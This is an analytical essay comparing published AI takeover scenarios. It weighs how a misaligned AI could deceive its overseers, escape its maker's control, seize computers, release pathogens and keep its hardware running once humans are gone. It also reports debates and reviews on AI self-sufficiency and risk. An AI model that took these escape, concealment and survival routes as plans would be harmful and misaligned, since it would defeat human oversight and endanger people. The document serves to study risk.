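The AI could also ration its chips. Suppose it runs only 1,000 of its 10,000 chips and stores the rest somewhere dry. At a failure rate of 9% a year, it uses up 90 chips annually, so the 9,000 spares last a century, provided they don't decay in storage. Gwern expects unused chips to last for many decades. But the AI would have only a tenth of its hardware to think with. If it can still improve its own software, its performance may not decline much, because a 10% gain in efficiency each year would offset the loss of 9% of the chips.

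So a shortage of chips would not shut down a careful AI within ten years, and perhaps not within fifty. AI Impacts is right that the AI must eventually learn to make more, but it would have to secure electricity much sooner.

### Power, spare parts and hands

According to the engineering site sysdesign-wiki, each H100 in Meta's machines draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would need up to 7 megawatts. If the rest of the servers and the cooling double that, the total is 14 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A large rooftop solar system with a peak of 7 kilowatts averages a fifth of that over the year, or 1.4 kilowatts, so the AI would need about one house's panels for each chip.

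It would also need to store electricity or stop every evening. Running for 14 hours of darkness takes 196 megawatt-hours, as much as 2,600 electric cars hold at 75 kilowatt-hours each. Any large sunny city has enough panels and batteries, but somebody would have to take the panels off 10,000 roofs, carry them to one place and wire them together. Two robots that each moved one roof's panels a day would need nearly 14 years. An AI that bought a solar farm and batteries before the disaster could skip this work, and a company could place that order today without anyone finding it odd.

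Spare parts are a smaller problem. Each year, at the failure rates of the Llama 3 run, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 140 new network switches and cables, 30 network cards, and a dozen each of power supplies and solid-state drives. Other companies' figures are similar or lower. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a monthly failure rate of 0.057% from the Chinese company Alibaba for links between servers and switches, or about 70 failures a year if each chip has one link. A few lorry-loads of parts would last for years, and a shrinking cluster can reuse parts from its dead servers.

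Somebody still has to fit them, about three times a day if the GPUs are included. Meta's engineers had to step in significantly only three times during the 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions. But software mostly deals with a broken server by working around it, and working around it has a cost when nobody ever fixes anything. If one bad GPU puts its whole server of eight out of use, the share of servers still working after a year at 9% is

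$$0.91^8 \approx 0.47.$$

The AI would lose more than half its computing in the first year instead of a tenth. In practice it could often keep using the other seven GPUs after one fails, but the difference shows how much depends on having even a few competent people in the building.

Some faults are also hard to find. In the newer Meta run, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including chips that kept running but gave wrong answers. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and some searches took days. Newer chips are not always more reliable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, memory errors are about three times as frequent on an H100 as on its predecessor, the A100. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), a study of two and a half years of errors on one large machine, estimates that big systems need 5 to 20% more hardware than they use, to cover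 for servers temporarily out of action.

Keeping the computers running requires an off-grid power supply, a stock of spare parts, and robots or people who can fit them, but not a whole robot economy. As of late 2026, an AI could buy the first two, but no robot on sale could be trusted to look after a data centre alone for ten years.

### Self-sufficient AI

The scavenging AI might survive for decades and still die out. Ajeya Cotra set a higher standard in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She calls AI systems self-sufficient if they and their machinery could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

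At first, the AIs would only have to use robots to maintain the existing power supply, buildings and chips. They could run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out. Then they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would also need substitutes for scarce materials, protection against solar storms and ways to live with their own pollution, all of which would take new science.

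Cotra's standard covers deployment as well as ability. An AI might be capable of running a power station through robots while people still did the work. If those people died, it might not get enough robots into place in time. She regards this as a strength of the definition, because forecasters must say how quickly companies will hand over the work. She expects a fast handover, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed.

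Cotra thinks there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, and more likely than not within ten. In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she divides the path to self-sufficiency into stages. If people stopped farming today, the tractors would stand still and output would fall by 100%. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can first produce anything without people. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to that point and AI production, from mines to data centres, is further off. She expects AIs to take over research first, and by then to be able to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

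In Cotra's order of events, AIs are for a time far better researchers than people but can't yet survive without them. She thinks AIs could plausibly seize and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work.

### Ten years or fifty

In 2026, Cotra defended her estimate in a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, which the magazine Asterisk published as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI was 50 years. He gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving.

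Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company grew, but they still aren't everywhere. Waymo has working driverless cars but will still need years to replace most taxis. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a truly humanlike robot prototype to the 100 million or billion cheap, durable robots that could stand in for people, and he doesn't think such a prototype exists yet.

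He complained that the robots of 2026 had poor hands and broke too easily. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A robot isn't worth buying if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal from a cut finger. Cotra thought the robots were probably limited more by their AI than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If so, a better AI could make existing robots useful almost immediately, and manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of them.

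Cotra suggested extrapolating if production starts to double every year. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots in the first year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. They would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Both dates fall within Lee's 10 to 20 years, so Cotra and Lee largely agree on how fast factories can grow but disagree about whether the doubling has begun. Cotra's ten-year estimate also requires either faster growth or an AI industry that can run on far fewer than 100 million robots.

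They also argued about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody writes down. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a certain machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that AI companies will want to train their systems on this work, because chip production is holding them back. She added that without such training, a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

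Lee wasn't sure there was much money in automating chip factories. He supposed that their routine jobs were mostly automated already and that the remaining staff were there to fix things, so replacing them would save some salaries without producing many more chips. But he agreed that anyone who could build more factories would profit. Cotra's case seems stronger for chip factories than for suppliers further back in the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that many components come from places where nobody has much reason to train an AI on the work. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could pick up unfamiliar jobs, so the argument again depends on whether such robots will exist in time.

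Lee expects companies to use specialised machines instead, which would do 95 to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. Companies would profit from that while still depending on people. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids began to spread quickly, even if their hands were bad. People could redesign other machines with bigger knobs for them to use. Cotra would predict later dates if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also thought a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought those might take decades to develop.

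### How few people would be enough

Cotra considers full self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks a weaker one, based on how many people an AI population needs, may matter more for policy. She guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. Once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of people whom it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

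She asked Lee about an AI that relied on a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces. He agreed that AI could direct willing humans through every job a decade or more before robots could do everything. *The Industrial Explosion* points out that directing people requires better thinking but no better machines. But Lee thought the number of people would be more like tens of millions. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the machinery jams, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable. Each job may take little time, but one group of people in one place can't do them all.

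The number of people an AI would need depends on what it is trying to keep running. Lee was counting the people needed to sustain a modern civilisation with all its products. An AI that only wanted to run 10,000 stored chips for ten years could perhaps manage with a few dozen technicians and a warehouse. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number of people needed every year. Until someone does, estimates for cases between these two extremes are mostly guesses.

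### What each AI has ready

The AIs in Christiano's 2021 story have probably solved most of this problem before they act, because automated factories already supply one another. A few of Lee's last 1% of jobs might still need people, but the AIs don't have to kill everyone, so people could keep doing those jobs. Christiano's 2019 account is riskier for the AIs, because the machines fail together in a crisis, possibly including the ones that keep the power on.

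*AI 2027* answers the self-destruction argument most fully. By the time Consensus-1 attacks, it has more than 30 million robots, even if the zones double only once a year. That is in the same range as the tens of millions of people whom Cotra thinks AI needs today. The zones also let the AI learn to run mines and factories in full view of people, who approve because they are wrong about its goals. AI Impacts thought such practice would expose the AI because people would treat it as a warning, but in an arms race they might welcome it.

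U3 in Clymer's story relies on people until 2031. If it lost 9% of its stockpiled chips a year, it would still have 62% of them by then, so it could plausibly do without a chip factory for those five years. Finding skilled people is harder. There are several times more survivors than Cotra's guess, but U3 doesn't choose them for their skills. If five people in the world know how to run some machine and each has a 3% chance of surviving, the chance that all five are dead is 86%. U3 would have done better to vaccinate some electricians and chip engineers along with its cult leaders. Instead it has to rebuild skilled industries by instructing beginners through earpieces, and the story skips over most of that work, which takes a few years.

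Gwern's Clippy has made no preparations for running without people. Most of the billion devices it has hijacked would stop working if the grid failed, and it has no stockpile, no solar farm and no way to do physical work except with some drones. It is also too big to be saved in the way that Byrnes and Gwern describe. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 50-terabyte Clippy would need 625 of them to hold one copy, and even the version that Gwern shrinks to 1% of that size would need seven. Gwern doesn't say whether Clippy2 is smaller. The unexplained nanomachines could do all the maintenance if they can build and repair things as well as kill. They would then be the self-sufficient industry that Turchin considers necessary.

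## Where the stories agree and how much their agreement proves

The four AIs control very different things when humans lose, and they deal with armies and upkeep in different ways.

| Story | Access before the point of no return | Who does the physical work | How the AI overcomes resistance | How it survives afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano (2021) | Factories, investment funds and armies, nearly all granted | Automated factories and robots | It already commands the weapons and controls what people can see | The automated economy keeps running |
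| *AI 2027* | One AI company and the trust of senior US officials, granted to an AI that deceives them | People in special economic zones, then robots | Nobody in charge wants to switch it off; later it runs both armies and uses a biological weapon | More than 30 million robots and their factories |
| Clymer | Its maker's data centres, stolen copies abroad and rented computers, mostly seized | Hired technicians, then survivors under guard | A war between states, then a pandemic | Stockpiled hardware, and human labour until 2031 |
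| Gwern | Internet access for one experiment, then hijacked computers and stolen money | Not explained | Speed and hacking, then nanomachines, plagues and nuclear war | Not explained |

### What the authors agree on

In all four stories, the AI escapes effective oversight before it can overpower anyone. In three of them it falsifies what its overseers see, and in the fourth, Clippy escapes on a night when nobody is watching.

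None of the AIs begins by fighting an army at full strength. They command it already, wear it down first or go around it.

Another AI also raises the alarm in every story, and people fail to act in time. Christiano's sceptical auditors can't explain what is wrong, the committee in *AI 2027* overrides the evidence from Agent-3, officials discount Claudius because it is a competitor's product, and LevAIthan's managers lack the authority to act. All four stories assume that people could build an AI good enough to detect a misaligned one and still lose to the misaligned one.

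The stories differ on how far intelligence can replace experience of the physical world. Christiano's AIs have run factories for years before they turn on anyone, and Consensus-1 inherits more than a year of work in the robot zones. U3 has about four months of laboratory work, and Clippy2 makes computer hardware of its own design a day after coming online. The low-integration stories will be much more believable to someone who thinks a very clever mind could work out most of chemistry and engineering from published work than to someone who thinks each new machine takes years of trial and error.

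### Trading ability for access

The less people give an AI, the more it has to invent, hide or steal. Consensus-1, for example, can use government laboratories because governments have put it in charge of nearly everything. U3 has to set up companies for its laboratory work, hire staff and lie to them. Clippy has no laboratory, so its successor needs machines that can apparently do without one.

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, two AI risk researchers, compared seven published takeover scenarios in 2021, including Critch's production web and three by Christiano. They sorted the scenarios by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. In a follow-up, Martin noticed that the slow scenarios assume strong pressure to deploy AI but only modest ability to take over, while the fast ones assume the opposite. An author who has AI improve slowly must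 explain why people keep deploying it for years despite accidents, but sudden improvement needs no such explanation because people have no time to react.

Clippy is close to the classic fast scenario, in which one system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In *AI 2027*, the AI improves within months, as in the fast scenarios, but people then spend more than two years handing it the economy, as in the slow ones. This puts the AI in a very strong position, but readers have to accept both rapid progress and a long period of misplaced trust.

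Martin described two opposing intuitions about how much an AI would need at the start. The first, based on economics, is that it would need a large share of the world's computing, wealth or military power, because everybody else would oppose it. The second, based on history, is that much less might be enough. In 1920 Hitler controlled almost nothing, and twenty years later he ruled much of Europe. But millions of people chose to follow or obey him, and existing institutions gave him control of an industrial state and its army. His rise is therefore much stronger evidence that an AI could start with little and persuade people to give it more, as in *AI 2027*, than that it could win with only what it steals.

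Numbers can partly make up for a lack of superhuman ability. Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped to run the funder now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Using figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that training the first human-level AI took 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that one copy needed 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of

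$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 320\ \text{million years.}$$

That is 320 million copies working for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. A reader pointed out that a developer who had spent nearly its whole budget on training couldn't afford to run them. Karnofsky replied that once a system proved that valuable, somebody would probably pay as much to use it as the developer had spent on training it.

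Karnofsky's first figure looks high compared with the models of 2026. Kaplan put most of that year's Claude models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the amount of computation Karnofsky assumes each copy needs, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. Companies could run more than that, because they also have the computers they use to serve customers. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at 50 times human speed, which makes them roughly equivalent to 15 million people. That is a twentieth of Karnofsky's workforce, but still more than ten times the number of active American troops.

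All these copies need computers that people can't switch off. Karnofsky called a site with such computers an AI headquarters. An AI might get one by recruiting people to rent the property, by pretending to do normal work on a company's servers, or by making a deal with a government. He expected companies to spread AI throughout the economy, which would make this easier. But he thought a world with few AIs might in many ways be more dangerous, because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto other people's servers, earn money and recruit helpers with few other AIs competing for the hardware.

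He may be right about computing power. But such a world also has fewer automated factories and weapons to take over, so the escaped AI would have more work to do after its first week.

Access also affects whether an AI would try to take over. U3 and Clippy start with the least access, and both act because they believe they are running out of time. An AI with equally little access that felt safe might do nothing for years.

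### What limits the models of 2026

In late 2026, the main reason to think that AI models couldn't do anything like this was still their limited ability. The best outside assessment is an October review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

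Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic also begins its argument about misalignment with ability. It first claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists among the limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models get larger.

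A second assessment followed about two weeks later, for which Anthropic shared much more internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

This matters most for routes like Clymer's and Gwern's, which don't require factories and armies to adopt AI first. If the models of 2026 are safe mainly because they aren't yet good enough at taking over their maker's computers and hiding from its monitors, they could stop being safe long before anyone builds a robot economy.

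### Four tests of plausibility

A reader can compare the routes by how much each account leaves unexplained, how much the AI has to invent, how easily people could discover it, and how many human decisions have to favor it.

Gwern leaves the largest gap, since he never says who makes the first nanomachine. Clymer skips most of the work of rebuilding skilled industries with untrained survivors. *AI 2027* covers the growth of the robot economy in detail but says very little about the coup that its AI decides not to attempt in 2027. Christiano says little about how systems built by competing companies in rival countries coordinate against people, a gap that is easy to miss because he writes in general terms. Counting gaps is also unfair to authors who give details that readers can check. Clymer gives dates, for example, so readers can check whether four months is long enough for U3's experiments.

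Christiano's AIs need to invent the least themselves. They rely on robots and software that can do ordinary industrial work, which thousands of people are already trying to build. *AI 2027* adds superintelligence within about a year, along with new weapons. U3 needs simulations of biology that are good enough to replace many experiments. Clippy needs a flaw in Linux that nobody else has found, a way to cut training from decades to days, and nanomachines, all within about a month. Companies and governments will pay for the technology in the first two stories, at least until the AI uses it against people. U3 and Clippy must make their most important discoveries alone and in secret.

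The risk of discovery depends partly on how long the AI has to hide. Suppose people had a 2% chance each month of finding proof of its plans. U3 needs about five months from taking over its maker's computers to releasing its weapon, so the chance that they find out in time is

$$1 - 0.98^{5} \approx 10\%.$$

Agent-4 and its successors have to hide for about 33 months, from September 2027 to the attack in mid-2030, which gives 49%. But the monthly chance is unlikely to be the same in both stories. U3's laboratories and armed camps would look suspicious to anyone who investigated them, whereas Agent-5 mostly does in public what officials have asked it to. Discovery would also hurt Agent-5 less in 2029, when it has robots and weapons, than U3 before its pathogens are ready.

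Clippy hides for only a few days and does it badly. In Christiano's main version, much less is hidden, and people hear warnings for years but can't tell whether they are true.

Karnofsky expected some warning signs of any takeover but doubted they would be enough, because people in revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win. A reader objected that nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover, so people would have a stronger reason to unite than they do in a civil war. That seems true once the threat is obvious, but that motive helps less in Clymer's story, where each government thinks the other is responsible.

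Human decisions are the hardest part to judge. Martin suggested that a scenario is less plausible if it requires people to get many important decisions wrong, and more plausible if it would happen whatever they chose at most stages. *AI 2027* does poorly by this standard, because two changed votes on a committee of ten would have stopped Agent-4. Clymer's story requires that an American president support an attack he didn't order and that no government take Claudius seriously.

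Christiano's 2021 story involves far more decisions than either, but no single one matters much, because if one company refuses to automate, a competitor probably will. Only a broad agreement could change the outcome, so the story is less fragile than the number of decisions suggests. Gwern's Clippy story needs the fewest decisions. MoogleBook has to give an experiment internet access, and a researcher has to leave it unattended overnight. Careless people are easy to find, which is the strongest point in favour of this route.

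Progress in AI would affect these tests differently. Better AI makes inventions easier and could fill some of the gaps by finding methods the authors couldn't think of, but it does less to make a committee's vote predictable. So if AI abilities keep growing quickly, the routes with little integration should gain plausibility faster than those that depend on people handing over factories and armies.

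### Sable's access before and after its escape

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a fifth story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call that part of the book "One Extinction Scenario", according to SuperSummary's study guide. In the near future, a fictional company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model.

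Galvanic first gives Sable a lot of computing power and a large set of mathematics problems. During this run Sable works out that it wants things its makers didn't intend, and it starts planning around them. Galvanic then rents it out to businesses as an ordinary AI worker. Nobody has put Sable in charge of an army or an industry at this stage. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company's control, and the copies obtain money and computers, recruit people and arrange laboratory work. U3 gets roughly as much access by similar means.

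Sable later causes a pandemic that comes in several waves. People turn to AI to design treatments and to replace workers who are sick or dead, so they give it more computers and robots. Sable thus creates the need for its own integration. It still depends on human industry at this point and becomes superintelligent only afterwards.

The story therefore combines two of the routes. Sable, like U3, needs little permission to cause the disaster, and like Agent-5, it then lets people build what it needs to survive without them. It avoids U3's shortage of workers this way, but only if people trust AI during a catastrophe and never find out that AI caused it. If anyone traced the disease to Sable, the pandemic would give governments an overwhelming reason to shut AI down.

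Sable needs human industry partly for the sake of the story. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, an online supplement to the book, explains that the authors wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable would then have easily become superintelligent, and the plot could have skipped from the start of the first chapter about Sable to the events of the third, leaving out its escape, its hired helpers and the pandemic. So if the AI improves fast enough, it needs very little of the access that takes up most of the story.

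They consider a faster version entirely possible, but wrote the slower one because it would feel more plausible to readers. They argue that real history often moves in sudden jumps that would look strange in fiction. Their examples include the world learning of the atomic bomb in August 1945, and ChatGPT's release in 2022, a year after experts said AI wouldn't master human language soon.

### What agreement between stories is worth

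The resemblance between these five stories is weaker evidence than it would be if five people had written them separately, because the authors know each other's work and several know each other. Before Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, he described several possible takeovers in *tales of takeover in ccf world*. He based them on a report by Tom Davidson that forecasts a fast but continuous rise in AI ability, and he talked to people involved with the report. He gave special thanks to Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI and later led *AI 2027*.

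Davidson also co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*. Its doubling times match those in *AI 2027*, but the authors had been discussing these questions for years, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been strangers. Clarke and Martin included Kokotajlo's scenario among the seven they compared, and they thanked Christiano for comments. Karnofsky thanked Carl Shulman, who had criticised the wording of Christiano's 2019 account.

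Writers who read each other's work can share mistakes, though they may also correct them, as Shulman tried to do. If all of them overestimate how much a superintelligence could learn without experiments, a sixth story from the same circle will probably contain the same error. RAND's team started from the hypothesis that no extinction scenario would hold up, and still arrived at some of the same requirements. That agreement is stronger evidence than another story by someone who already expected a takeover.

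People also have to be able to follow a published story. This is acknowledged unusually openly in the explanation for Sable's slow expansion, and retelling can simplify a story further. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes made for its 40-minute video about the book. The video leaves out the large set of mathematics problems and the repeated waves of disease to keep the plot simple. It also makes Sable more like existing models, whereas in the book Sable can do things that today's best models can't, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. AI in Context had good reasons for these changes, but someone who knew both versions might mistake their similar plots for independent support.

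The need for a plot affects the low-integration routes in two ways. Writers may leave out the fastest routes because a superintelligence that wins in an afternoon by incomprehensible means gives them nothing to describe. That would make takeover seem to need more steps than it does. But writers who have decided to describe a takeover must also get their AI past every obstacle. Clymer, for example, would have had no story if a laboratory technician had called the police in April. Ignored warnings may appear in all four stories partly because they make good drama and partly because the writers think people would really ignore them.

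Long stories have another problem, which some invented numbers make clear. Suppose a takeover takes ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole plan works with probability

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%,$$

even though every step looks likely. A vivid story can hide this, because a reader who accepts each event as it happens may end up believing the whole sequence.

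A capable AI wouldn't always give up after one failure, though. If it had a backup method for each step that worked half the time when the first method failed, each step would succeed 90% of the time and the whole plan 35% of the time. Dividing a plan into smaller steps also makes it look less likely if each step isn't given a higher chance of success. The calculation is a good reason not to trust a detailed plot, but it doesn't give the probability of a takeover.

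Having several routes raises the total risk, by an amount that depends on what they share. Suppose each of four routes has a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.9^{4} \approx 34\%.$$

If four routes to takeover each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 34% if they are independent and 10% if they are fully correlated, so that either all of them work or none do. The truth probably lies between these figures. Suppose all four routes need an AI that can hide its goals from its makers. If there is a 20% chance of such an AI, and each route then has a separate 50% chance of working, each route alone still has a 10% chance, but the chance that at least one works is about 19%. In this example, a reliable way to detect hidden goals would block all four routes, while blocking only one route would lower the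 total from about 19% to 17.5%.

The four stories share several such requirements. The AI has to be misaligned, people have to miss the evidence or fail to act on it, and no comparably capable AI that is loyal to humans can stop it. The stories differ more in how the AI gets physical work done, and extra routes add the most risk there. A lack of robots would stop Christiano's AIs but not U3, which uses people. U3 would fail without enough obedient human workers, but an AI with nanomachines might not, if such machines are possible.

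Researchers agreed much less than the similar plots suggest. In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The five scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, each of Christiano's two processes from 2019, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

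On average, respondents gave the superintelligence scenario 16%, Christiano's two processes 34% combined, war and misuse 26% combined, and other scenarios 25%. (These add up to 101% because of rounding.) So they considered Christiano's processes, which involve deep integration, together about twice as likely as the superintelligence scenario, which needs the least. But the survey defined the superintelligence by how quickly it became powerful and didn't specify how much access it started with. Its definition of Christiano's first process also included a permanent loss of only some human influence, which is less than a takeover.

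The averages also hide large differences. At least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more, while nearly two-thirds of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for being as sure as they would be of the odds on a fair die. Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and Christiano, for one, has since moved back towards a fast takeover that begins inside a single company.

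The highest median, 20%, went to "other scenarios". Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no published account.
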